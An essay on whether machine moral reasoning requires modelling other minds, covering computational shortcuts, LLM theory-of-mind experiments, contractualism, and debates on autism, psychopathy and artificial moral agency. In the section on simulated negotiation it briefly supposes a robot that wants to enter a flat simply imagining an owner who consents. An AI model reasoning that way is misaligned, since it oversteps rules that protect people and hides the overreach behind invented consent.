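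Suppose that A notices B alternating between heads and tails, and expects tails next. A should then play tails too. But if B is also good at predicting, she will expect this and play heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. They could both predict well if at least one of them chose at random with probabilities that the other could learn. But a perfectly rational player chooses at random only if both options are worth exactly the same to her, and the chance that her tastes and predictions balance so precisely is zero. Foster and Young showed that even if the players think far ahead, and whatever learning method they use, somebody's predicted probabilities are badly wrong for a positive fraction of the time.

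The proof is about players trying to outguess each other. A thief might try to outguess the care robot, but a neighbour bringing soup has no reason to. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may still find regular patterns, such as a steady proportion of heads over many days. A city planner could therefore usefully forecast average behaviour even if the people involved can't predict one another. The robots, though, are players rather than outside observers, because people respond to what they do.

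*Collective motion of predictive swarms* suggests what might happen if every robot made its own forecast. In its simulations, agents competed for a resource and acted on their predictions. Even a little prediction made the swarm unlikely to settle into a stable pattern. Predictors did well when there were only a few of them among many simpler agents, but when there were many, those that predicted more got less of the resource.

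People's responses to a prediction can also make it more reliable. If everybody expects drivers to stop at red lights, driving on green is safer and ignoring a red is more dangerous, so drivers have more reason to stop. People also make promises and publish timetables so that others can predict what they will do. The care robot can be fairly sure that the bin lorry will come on a particular Tuesday three months from now, though nobody can forecast whether it will rain that day.

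## Ways to make the computation manageable

A care robot that can't check every combination of its neighbours' choices has to leave something out. It might count the neighbours without considering who they are, or follow a rule somebody worked out years ago. These shortcuts can save an enormous amount of computation, but each makes a particular kind of moral mistake more likely.

### Counting people instead of identifying them

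In the shared boiler case, as in many others, it matters how many people do something but not which people do it. Computer scientists call this property *anonymity*. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (2019) gives the example that if all firefighters of one type put out the same amount of fire, it doesn't matter which of them turn up. Forty people with two options each have about 1.1 trillion combinations of choices, but a machine that needs only the number choosing the first option, from 0 to 40, has 41 cases to consider. With four options each, it has 12,341 sets of counts to consider instead of 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations.

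Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2017), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations*, used anonymity to speed up interactive POMDPs, in which an agent plans while modelling what other agents believe and want. In the main example, the police have two riot squads to send to three protest sites. Some protesters are peaceful and others are disruptive, and the police need to predict only how many of each kind will be at each site. For five protesters and three rounds, the original method took 2,480 seconds to find the best plan. Counting protesters cut this to 24 seconds, and also ignoring movements that couldn't affect a site cut it to 18, with equally good plans. The original method could handle only about five protesters. Counting, combined with a faster search, could handle 2,000, though a four-round plan for that many took just under six hours.

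Counting doesn't make planning further ahead much easier, since the number of possible futures still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The method also assumes that protesters act independently, given the situation at the sites. Friends who arrive and leave together violate this assumption, so the designer would have to model them as a group.

The moral risk is that the machine overlooks someone who differs from the rest. It treats a peaceful protester in a wheelchair like any other peaceful protester, although she can't easily get out of the way when the riot squads arrive. Sonu and colleagues call their example an academic abstraction that leaves out the complexities of real protests.

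A designer can often correct this kind of mistake with little extra computation. Suppose one resident in the building with 20 flats and one boiler needs extra-hot baths for her painful joints. If the robot treats her as a separate type, it has 40 cases to consider instead of 21. The number returns to about a million only if each of the 20 residents is a separate type. The robot can therefore count residents by type and still take her needs into account, but somebody has to find out about her joints first.

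*Mean-field* methods, which physicists first used for large numbers of particles, simplify the crowd further. The robot assumes that a fixed proportion of the other residents, say 30%, will run an extra-hot bath, and chooses its best response. If the others reason in the same way, the designer looks for a proportion that will actually occur when everyone expects it. The approximation generally improves as the crowd grows, because each person has less effect on the proportion.

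In a small group, however, the average can mislead. If each of the 20 flats has a 0.3 probability of running an extra-hot bath, the average is six baths, which the boiler can supply. But on about 23% of evenings, eight or more flats will run one, and everyone will lose their hot water.

### Stopping after two levels

A machine can also limit how many levels of beliefs about beliefs it models. With four models of the other agent at each level, a machine that stops at level 2 has to solve 16 planning problems, compared with 256 at level 4. Whether level 2 is enough depends on how many levels people use when they reason about others.

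Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, estimated this from experiments. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Perfectly rational players who expected the same of one another would all pick 0. In experiments, the average is usually between 20 and 35.

In Camerer and colleagues' explanation, a player who takes no steps of reasoning picks at random, which gives an average of 50. A one-step player expects everyone else to do that and picks two thirds of 50, or 33. A two-step player expects a mixture of these two types, and so on. The proportion of players who take *k* steps is

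f(*k*) = e^(−τ) τ^*k* / *k*!

where τ is the average number of steps. Across 24 sets of results from this game, the median estimate of τ was 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 fitted nearly 100 games of various kinds, and Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a general estimate.

If τ, the average number of reasoning steps, is 1.5, about 81% of players take two steps or fewer. A two-step player picks 27, a three-step player 24 and a four-step player 23, so each extra step changes the answer less. With this mix of players, the winning number is about 22. A machine that assumed the other players were perfectly rational would pick 0 and do worse than one that stopped after two steps.

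Simulations suggest a similar limit. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) had simulated players compete in four zero-sum games, including rock, paper, scissors and a bidding game with numbered tokens. A first-order player considered what its opponent believed and wanted, and a second-order player also considered what the opponent thought the player itself believed and wanted. Both clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, but a third order added little. In *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014), they found a similar pattern among agents who traded with one another.

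Language models may reason further than people do. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared the two in a pair of games. In the first, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The 67 people and the models always played the employee, for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked the employee's choices and anticipated how its own choices would affect them. Three of the models played under two different prompts, one of which told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. The table gives the average payoff per round:

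| Player | Ordinary prompt | Told to predict first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.284 | 0.448 |
| DeepSeek | 0.359 | 0.502 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.371 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 0.533 | Not tested |
| People | 0.545 | Not tested |

GPT-5 did about as well as people, as did GPT-4.1 when it had to predict first. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked in at least 95% of rounds, while people shirked in about two thirds. Predicting first raised every model's payoff, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped partly by getting the models to vary their choices.

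The second game was rock, paper, scissors against programs that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. The best reply is to reason exactly one level higher than the opponent. GPT-5 outscored both people and DeepSeek against all three programs, and its score rose as the programs became more sophisticated, whereas the others' scores fell. Sohail and colleagues also estimated each player's level from their choices, though in 45% of rounds the estimate was too uncertain to use. GPT-5 usually reasoned one level above each program, while people clearly did so only against the simplest one.

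The comparison favoured the models in some ways, because they could see a record of the last ten rounds, while people had to remember them and choose within three seconds. Sohail and colleagues tested the models between August and October 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A robot that stops at level 2 should therefore be able to predict most people, but another machine might outguess it.

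Stopping early can also make a robot tactless. Suppose the old man knows that his daughter secretly pays his heating bill and that she thinks he hasn't noticed. He says nothing because he doesn't want to embarrass her. To understand his silence, the robot has to represent what he believes about her belief about what he knows. That is three levels, and the simulated players gained little from going beyond two. A robot that stopped at two would see only that the daughter was mistaken, and might try to help by correcting her.

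### Positions instead of people

No one can collect objections from everyone a principle might affect, so Scanlon's contractualism relies on what he calls *generic reasons*, the reasons people typically have because of their position.

Suppose a city of 500,000 people has to choose among five rules for when care robots should report missing cash. Asking every resident about every rule would produce 2.5 million answers. But most objections would come from people in a few positions, such as a resident who might lose money or an honest helper who might be suspected. With four positions, there are only 20 sets of objections to consider, however many people live in the city.

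Scanlon also compares objections one person at a time, without adding them up. In his best-known example, Jones is trapped in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks, and the station can only rescue him now by interrupting its broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks it should rescue him however many people are watching, because no single viewer's objection is as strong as Jones's. A machine that followed this reasoning wouldn't need to know the size of the audience. But many philosophers think numbers sometimes matter. If a rescuer can save either one person from losing an arm or a thousand others from losing a hand, comparing objections one at a time seems to favour the one person.

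Relying on generic reasons risks the moral mistake of stereotyping. People who live alone generally have reason to want company, but the old man may live alone because he likes it. A robot that assumed he wanted what people in his position generally have reason to want would keep inviting visitors he didn't want. But Scanlon uses generic reasons to assess principles, not to describe individuals, and nobody could reasonably reject the principle that the robot should ask the man before inviting anyone.

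### Thinking harder when more is at stake

A machine can use different methods for different decisions. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) start from an ideal in which everyone affected by a decision bargains over it with full information and unlimited time. AI systems can't hold such negotiations, so Levine and colleagues propose that they approximate the result, using methods that need more computation only when a better answer justifies it.

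The methods differ in how the bargaining happens and what it covers. People can negotiate, or a machine can simulate the negotiation or reuse the result of an earlier one. The bargain may cover a single case, the weight given to each person's welfare, or a general rule. A citizens' assembly on one question takes a lot of resources, while following an existing rule takes almost none. Universalization falls between the two because it needs a simulation but not a detailed model of each person.

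Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method with the highest expected value of

(gain₁ × gain₂ × ... × gain_N) − cost of the method

where each gain is how much better off one affected person is than they would be without an agreement. Suppose that water is coming through the old man's ceiling, and the owner of the flat upstairs is away and can't be reached. The robot has a spare key, but it also has a rule against entering other people's flats. If it follows the rule, nobody gains anything. If it simulates a negotiation, it may conclude that the owner would want somebody to turn off the tap. Say that this would be worth 6 to the owner and 5 to the old man, which makes a product of 30, and that the simulation costs 2. The simulation is then worth running if the chance of finding such an agreement is above one in 15. If the robot only wanted to borrow an umbrella from the flat, the owner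 would gain nothing, and it might as well follow the rule.

The formula is awkward for larger groups. If ten neighbours each gain 2 units, the product is 1,024, but if they each gain 0.5 units, it is about 0.001. Whether a decision deserves more thought therefore depends heavily on the units in which the designer measures gains. If even one neighbour breaks even, the product is zero. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one way of making their idea precise.

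One experiment tested four language models on 240 cases that an AI agent might encounter, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the 120 hard cases, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule normally protects. One prompt told the models to apply rules, another to simulate a negotiation, and a third to choose between these methods based on the stakes and how unusual the case was. A fourth only asked for a decision.

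All the prompts produced nearly perfect results on the easy cases. On the hard cases, applying rules was much less accurate, while simulated negotiation remained almost perfect. However, negotiation generated the most text, which makes it slow and expensive. Models that chose their own method achieved high accuracy at a cost between the two. The benefit was clearest for the smallest model, o4-mini.

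Levine and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and defined the right answer as the one an ideal negotiation would reach, so the near-perfect score for simulated negotiation is less impressive than it looks. The experiment shows that models can carry out the method when told to and can often recognise when they need it, but not that the agreements are morally right.

Unlike a real negotiation, a simulated one can also go wrong because the owner isn't there to object. A robot whose goal is to enter the flat could simply imagine an owner who agrees. The robot can also mistakenly choose the method that needs less computation. A neighbour taking banknotes from a wallet may look like an ordinary errand, so the robot might not do the extra reasoning that would reveal a theft.

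### One response for everyone who might ask

A chatbot usually can't tell who has sent it a message. *Claude's constitution*, Anthropic's 2026 document about how it wants its general-access models to behave, recommends imagining the range of people who could plausibly send a given message and choosing the response that would be best overall.

Suppose that 1,000 people write that their father has forgotten the password for his online bank account, and ask how to get in. Most of them want to help him pay his bills, but some want to rob him. The model can explain how to get around the login, explain how to ask the bank for authorised access, or refuse. The table gives invented values for each response:

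| Response | Value per helper | Value per thief | Total with 20 thieves | Total with 1 thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how to get around the login | 2 | −300 | −4,040 | 1,698 |
| Explain authorised access | 1.5 | −5 | 1,370 | 1,493.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 20 thieves, the model should explain authorised access, but with only one, explaining how to get around the login is slightly better. The best answer changes at about one thief in 590. Refusing is never best with these numbers, though it would be if authorised access were nearly as useful to thieves as getting around the login.

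The care robot made a similar calculation about its neighbour, but its decision affected one visit. The model's response goes to everyone who sends the same words, so "What if everybody did that?" is a practical question. The calculation also stays small, because three responses and two kinds of sender need only six values, however many people write.

This method leaves out the person who is asking. A daughter whose father needs his money today gets the slower answer because of thieves she has never met. That may be justified, but the same reasoning could also justify profiling. If people who made spelling mistakes were slightly more likely to be thieves, giving all of them a less useful answer might score better. A table of values can't determine which facts about a sender the model may use, so a designer would have to decide.

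The proportions may also change. If the model gave fuller instructions to anyone who claimed power of attorney, thieves would soon start claiming it. The designer has to consider how people will respond to the policy, as with the pedestrians and the cautious cars.

### Rules and institutions

The bank's procedure for authorised access is a shortcut because bank staff have already worked out how to help relatives without helping thieves. The model only needs the fact that the procedure exists.

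*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) points out that rules also reduce the number of plans a machine has to compare. A robot with four possible actions at each of five steps has 1,024 plans. If a rule forbids one of the actions, 243 remain. But as the number of people and steps grows, the robot has to check the rules more often and may eventually find that every plan breaks one.

Rules also reduce computation by making other people's behaviour easier to predict. If the 20 flats adopt a rota for extra-hot baths, the robot can look up whose turn it is instead of predicting what 19 neighbours will do. This works only if most of them keep to the rota, so the building may also need a caretaker or a boiler timer to enforce it.

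Stored answers can go out of date or fail to fit a case nobody thought of. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. and a New Year's Eve party that all the affected neighbours have agreed to. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably stop the party. A system that knew about it, and understood that the rule was meant to protect the neighbours, could allow an exception. Similarly, an "emergency vehicles only" sign might permit a doctor's ordinary car but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend.

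A machine needs to know the reason for a rule to make such exceptions. Anthropic writes in *Claude's new constitution* that its earlier constitution was a list of standalone principles. The company now tries to explain its reasons to the model, because it thinks a model needs to understand them to use good judgement in new situations.

But exceptions make rules less predictable, and predictability is what makes them useful to other people. If robots may enter a flat whenever they think the owner would agree, the owner can no longer rely on a locked door to keep them out. However, robots that never enter without permission will fail to prevent some damage, such as a collapsed ceiling. Which is worse depends on how often robots misjudge what owners would agree to, and owners can't easily check this in advance.

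### How many people and how far ahead

Kanwal and colleagues offer a general way to describe these compromises. *Breadth* is the number of people or groups that a machine distinguishes plus the number of connections between them that it models. *Depth* is, informally, how thoroughly the machine reasons about them, including how many perspectives it considers. In the mathematics, it is simply the number of steps ahead for which the machine works out the consequences. If *b* is breadth and *H* is depth, the cost is

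αb + βbH^p

where α is the cost of representing each person or connection, β is the cost of following it forward, and p is at least 1.

In an example where all three constants are 1, the robot has a budget of 120, and everyone affects everyone else, three people have three connections between them, so *b* is 6 and the robot can look 19 steps ahead. With five people, *b* is 15 and it can look seven steps ahead. With ten, *b* is 55 and it can look only one step ahead, and with 15 it can't look ahead at all. These figures are optimistic because the formula counts the computation needed to follow one plan but not to search through the alternatives.

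Kanwal and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example about a social network. It has two extremists, two moderates and a fifth user who connects them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists or sanction the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarization at first, but they also cause resentment that fades slowly. The table scores the results, with higher numbers being better:

| Steps considered | Sanction extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
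|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only two steps ahead will sanction all three users, which turns out worse in the long run. A moderator who looks much further ahead but treats the connector and the extremists as one group will make the same mistake, because that grouping rules out sanctioning only the extremists. Counting users makes this grouping error more likely, and in this case looking further ahead cannot correct it.

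The framework could also explain some moral disagreements. The daughter might consider what reporting the neighbour would do to her father's friendships, while the robot considers the effect on the whole building but only for the next day. They could reach different conclusions even if they cared about the same things.

Kanwal and colleagues interpret ethical theories as different ways of allocating limited computation. They describe utilitarianism as considering many people in moderate depth, contractualism as considering a few people in great depth, and virtue ethics as relying on habits learned beforehand, without looking ahead at the moment of choice. They call these descriptions caricatures. The one of contractualism fits Scanlon poorly in at least one respect, since his generic reasons can cover any number of people.

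Many Kantians would object to the comparison because the framework assumes that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare over time, with later welfare counting for less. It then measures how far each strategy falls short of that. By this standard, refusing to make a false promise is a mistake whenever lying would have produced more welfare, even though a Kantian who refuses isn't trying to estimate total welfare with less computation.

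The framework also assumes that the machine already knows how people affect one another and what is good for each of them. Its examples therefore measure only the harm from considering too few people or too few steps. A robot with unlimited computation could still misjudge the neighbour if it was wrong about why she took the money.

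## Whether an agent can reason morally without modelling other minds

An agent that reasoned well about right and wrong without modelling other minds would count against the claim that moral reasoning requires such modelling. Philosophers have suggested several candidates, including a self-driving car with a single moral rule and people whom psychologists once thought unable to infer others' mental states.

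### Good rules in a narrow setting

The cash machine doesn't reason about ethics, so it isn't a counter-example. *Making Moral Machines*, by Formosa and Ryan, describes a machine that arguably does reason about ethics. A self-driving car that can't avoid hitting somebody counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves into the lane with fewer, on the principle that it ought to maximise total happiness. The car represents a moral principle and applies it to situations its designers never saw, but it doesn't represent what any of the pedestrians believe, want or intend.

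Formosa and Ryan call its judgment simplistic, but think engineers could probably build something like it already. They distinguish machines that can handle moral problems in one area from machines that could handle almost any moral problem. Arkin's software for military robots, for example, applies the rules of war but couldn't advise a doctor on how to balance a patient's privacy against the duty of care.

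The usual reply is that the car's designers modelled the minds. They assumed that every pedestrian wants to live and built that assumption into the rule, so the car doesn't have to work out what they want. The rule also fails when the outcome depends on the pedestrians' mental states. Suppose that two people in the left lane have seen the car and are about to jump clear, while a man in the right lane is looking at his phone. The car counts two people against one and hits the man. Its designers could add a rule about people looking at phones, but they would then need another for people who see the car and freeze, and would soon be in the same position as the programmer of Briggs's soda-can robot.

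This reply is right about the rule's limits, but it makes a large concession, since it was the designers who had to think about minds and not the car. As long as the car stays in a setting where the designers' assumptions hold, it can act well without modelling anyone's mind.

A critic could still say that the car isn't doing its own moral reasoning. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that many artificial systems rely on *moral deference*, taking their moral judgments from somebody else. A man who gives up meat only because his sister says eating it is wrong may be doing the right thing, but he would struggle to explain why it is wrong. Gudmunsen concludes that a system like this could respond to moral reasons but wouldn't be responsible for what it did. That rules out the car as an artificial moral agent only if such agents have to be responsible, which many people who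 build them don't require.

### Strict liability

Courts also sometimes hold people liable without considering their state of mind. *Strict liability* requires no proof that they meant any harm, knew about it or were careless. It applies to broken contracts, dog bites and some crimes. In 1986 the House of Lords upheld the conviction of a firm of chemists that had supplied drugs on forged prescriptions, although nobody suggested that the firm should have spotted the forgeries. In 2007 the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for possessing a stun gun that they said they had mistaken for a torch.

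The practice has limits, though. English judges presume that a crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly intended otherwise. In 1969 the House of Lords used this presumption to quash the conviction of a teacher whose tenants had smoked cannabis in her farmhouse without her knowledge. Murder requires an intention to kill or do serious harm. Even under strict liability, courts rarely disregard the defendant's state of mind completely. The two men had to know that they had the object, though not what it was, and a judge can consider an offender's honest mistake when sentencing.

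A machine could apply a strict liability rule without modelling anyone's mind. But deciding where to have such a rule requires some idea of how people will respond to it. Chemists who know that an honest mistake is no excuse may check prescriptions more carefully, which is one of the main arguments for the rule. Lawmakers can adopt it without thinking that a chemist who makes an honest mistake has done anything *morally* wrong.

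### Autism and psychopathy

In the cases of cars and courts, one could object that somebody else did the thinking. That objection doesn't apply to people who reason for themselves, and Kennett (2002) compared two groups of such people in *Autism, empathy and moral agency*.

Psychopaths, in the clinical sense, are callous and manipulative and feel little remorse. Kennett argued that a lack of empathy, though a common explanation, can't be what makes them amoral. The literature of the time said that autistic people lack empathy too, yet many of them care a great deal about doing right. She thought psychopaths instead lack the concern to act on reasons that Kant called reverence for the moral law. Autistic people can have this concern even if they find it hard to tell what others think or feel. Kennett took this as support for Kant against David Hume, who based morality on sympathy.

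Bollard (2013), in *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency*, discusses Kennett's main examples, Temple Grandin and Jim Sinclair, who are both autistic. Grandin built up a mental library of how people had behaved in different situations and replayed the scenes like videotapes until she could predict what people would do in similar ones. Sinclair once met somebody who was sobbing with grief. Sinclair could tell that the person was upset and that something would help, but didn't know what, and eventually worked out that the person needed to be touched. Kennett sees this as a concern to do the right thing, whatever that turned out to be.

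Psychopaths seem to have the opposite combination. In one study that Bollard describes, 25 psychopaths did just as well as 25 other people at explaining the behaviour of characters in stories, which required working out what the characters were thinking.

In *Autism, Morality and Empathy*, Frédérique de Vignemont and Uta Frith ask how autistic people can have a sense of morality when psychopaths do not. Driver (2010), in *Caring and Empathy*, quotes their version of the puzzle, which consists of four claims that can't all be true:

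- Empathy is the only source of morality.
- People who have no empathy should have no morality.
- Autistic people lack empathy.
- Autistic people have a sense of morality.

McGeer (2008), in *Varieties of moral agency*, agrees with Kennett that empathy is not the only source of morality, but does not accept that reason takes its place. On McGeer's account, reason controls impulses, reveals larger aims and finds ways to achieve them, but feeling determines which aims a person pursues. These feelings come from concern for other people's welfare, concern for one's place in society, and concern for what McGeer calls "cosmic" order, which includes abstract standards such as justice. McGeer suggests that autistic people may have a particularly strong concern for order because the social world is so confusing to them. If somebody pushes in front of a child in the lunch queue, one classmate may object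 out of pity and an autistic classmate may object because it isn't fair, and McGeer counts both motives as moral.

McGeer also doubts Kennett's evidence, because somebody who sticks firmly to moral rules may value what the rules are for, or may just like rules. Scholten van Aschat reports in *Modern sentimentalism is generally ‘Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes’* that the philosopher Heidi Maibom raises a similar doubt about McGeer's theory. A love of order can lead people to tidy their rooms, so it needs something more to make it moral. Maibom suspects that reason provides this, since in McGeer's theory reason puts larger aims above self-interest.

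Bollard rejects the claim that autistic people lack empathy, because the word covers two abilities. *Cognitive* empathy is working out what somebody thinks or feels, and *affective* empathy is having an appropriate emotion in response. In one study, parents playing with their children pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did were as likely as other children to react with emotion and offer comfort. Psychopaths notice distress but respond to it much less. Their lack of affective empathy could therefore explain the moral difference between them and autistic people after all, and Sinclair may have acted either from duty or from a wish to comfort somebody.

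Most of this dispute is about what moves people to act, whereas the case for modelling other minds rests on how Grandin and Sinclair found out what to do. Oliver Sacks, the neurologist who wrote about Grandin, describes her as computing other people's intentions and states of mind. Her library therefore differed from the traffic engineer's counts, because she was using it to model minds, slowly and deliberately, as a machine might. Kennett agrees that empathy is useful as evidence of what other people's interests are. Someone who lacks it can cause distress even if they care about others. For example, a 14-year-old autistic boy called Jerry left his family on a day trip and walked ten miles back to their hotel, without realising that they would worry.

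Many researchers also now reject the view that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Even in the 1985 experiment that made the idea famous, four of the 20 autistic children passed the Sally and Anne test. Gernsbacher and Yergeau reviewed the later evidence in 2019 and found that important results had failed to replicate and that different tests of theory of mind often gave conflicting results. Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, argues that the misunderstanding is mutual, since other people are often bad at reading autistic people. Philosophers have nevertheless used the supposed deficit to question autistic people's moral agency. Critical Neurodiversity's *Do Neurotypicals Have Intact Moral Agency?* (2020) criticises this reasoning. The most extreme version, by Deborah Barnbaum, excludes autistic people from the moral community. *Fine Cuts of Moral Agency* instead points to evidence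 that many autistic people have moral understanding and that others rightly hold them accountable.

So autism shows at most that people can reason morally without modelling other minds quickly or by intuition. It doesn't show that such modelling is unnecessary.

Psychopathy provides better evidence that modelling other minds isn't *sufficient* for moral reasoning. Driver points out that deceiving people requires seeing things from their position, just as comforting them does. It is harder to say what psychopaths lack. A lack of concern for others may not be the whole explanation, because they are also often impulsive and bad at planning. Some philosophers think psychopaths understand morality well enough and are simply bad moral agents. If so, psychopaths can reason morally but don't act on it, and the evidence shows only that modelling minds isn't enough for *behaving* well.

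### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, count some machines as moral agents even if they have no mental states. They call this "mind-less morality". In their view, an agent has to respond to its surroundings, change its own state without an outside prompt, and change the rules that govern how its state changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on how much detail the observer's description includes. They call a moral agent good if all its actions respect a threshold, which for software can be a number, and evil if any action violates it.

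Suppose the care robot runs the old man's baths and learns when he likes to have them. If the threshold is a water temperature of 43°C, Floridi and Sanders would call the robot good as long as every bath stays below that, and evil if a single bath reaches 60°C. The cause may be a faulty sensor, but they separate morality from responsibility, so calling the robot evil doesn't mean blaming it. They also allow animals and organisations to be moral agents.

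*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that this depends too much on the observer. A user may see a robot that adapts, while its designer sees a fixed table of rules. On the paper's view, a machine whose table nobody can modify isn't a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

Having a mind is different from modelling one. The maze program of Baker and colleagues attributes goals to the figures it observes, though few people would say it has a mind. A newborn baby has experiences but can't work out what others believe. A mindless machine could therefore meet the requirement to model other minds, and Floridi and Sanders could accept that requirement without giving up their view.

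The bath robot is still a possible counter-example, because it neither has a mind nor models one. It doesn't need to model minds because a thermometer shows whether it has crossed the threshold. If the threshold were instead "never accuse an honest helper of theft", whether an accusation crossed it would depend on what the helper intended. The robot could respect this threshold by never accusing anybody, but then it would be no use against a thief. To protect the man's money as well, it would have to form a view about people's intentions.

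Other philosophers require more of the machine's own mind. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them. Semler argues that the AI systems of the time were neither, since they had no real beliefs or intentions and so couldn't act in the relevant sense. Gudmunsen agrees that moral agents need such states but thinks that many artificial systems already have them. For Gudmunsen, a state is a belief if it functions as one and others can sensibly interpret it as one.

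### Whether understanding suffering takes feeling

Some philosophers think a machine might correctly infer that somebody is in pain and still not understand what that means if it lacks *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt side of experience. A machine could store the fact that a stove is hot, reason about it and move its arm away without feeling anything.

Carissa Véliz argues that a competent moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. It needn't have felt every kind of pain, but an agent that had never felt anything wouldn't be moved by moral reasons. Véliz calls algorithms "moral zombies", after the imaginary beings in philosophy that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Raffaele Rodogno compares wrongness to colour. He argues that a blind woman with a device that reads light frequencies could draw most of the usual conclusions about colours, but wouldn't grasp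 the connection between a colour and feeling calm, because it depends on what the colour looks like. Similarly, someone who had never felt a moral emotion such as guilt would miss part of what "wrong" means.

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that the blind woman still has the concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and even why. People can also understand part of what pain is from the outside, and they rely on this understanding whenever somebody else is hurt. A machine could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this would be enough for the machine to know its obligations.

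People's moral understanding also goes well beyond what they have felt. They can see why it may be wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what an octopus feels. Having been sad doesn't tell somebody what depression is like, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the comparison. Véliz can reply that everybody in these examples has felt *something*. Semler accepts that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, which makes the claim partly speculative. But Semler argues that Véliz's side must then explain why a little felt experience matters so much when it is so unlike most of what it is supposed to help people understand.

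Feeling may provide a sense of scale. Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror's view that it matters that somebody was hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt felt like. It is harder to judge how much somebody was hurt. Anybody who has burned a hand has a rough idea of how bad a burn is compared with a noisy night. A machine that had never felt either would have to work this out from what people say and what they would give up to avoid each one. Doctors do something similar when they ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10, so the task isn't hopeless. But if Semler is right that feeling is unnecessary, a machine without it needs better models of other people than a human does, because it can't fill the gaps from its own experience.

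Another argument against requiring consciousness is that nobody can check for it. People decide whether others are moral agents without being able to observe their consciousness, so consciousness can't be part of what they are deciding. The philosopher Kenneth Himma replies that this confuses what makes something a moral agent with how anyone could tell. Gudmunsen accepts that people know other humans are conscious, but defends a version of the argument for non-humans. If half of the watery stuff on a planet were H₂O and half were another chemical, and nobody could ever tell them apart, the inhabitants' word for water would cover both. Gudmunsen argues that, in the same way, "moral agent" can't depend on a property of non-humans that nobody can detect.

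Himma seems to have the stronger argument. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, even if no one could ever detect it. Similarly, if consciousness matters to moral agency, the difficulty of detecting it in machines would be a serious practical problem, but not a reason to drop the requirement.

### What remains of the requirement

The car and the bath robot show only that some jobs don't need models of other minds, which is consistent with the modest claim that such models are useful in some cases.

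The claim that a machine needs models of other minds *to be competent across cases* holds in a narrower form. It can't require a machine to have feelings of its own or to read people by intuition, and it doesn't apply to jobs narrow enough for fixed rules. But a machine that lives among people and has to deal with errands, mistakes and lies must have and use information about what they believe and intend. Grandin and Sinclair worked hard to get this information when it didn't come easily, which suggests that it is hard to do without.

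The hardest claim to defend is that modelling other minds is *part of what moral agency is*. Kant describes a man who neglects his talents because he prefers an easy life. If this man were alone on a desert island with no hope of rescue and asked himself whether he ought to develop his talents, he would seem to be reasoning morally, although there would be nobody else whose mind he could model. People who think all duties are owed to others will say he is only deciding how to spend his time.

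Even for duties to others, an agent can begin with a very small model of other minds. It has to recognise that other people have interests and treat those interests as reasons to act. Sinclair did both before having any idea what the sobbing person needed.
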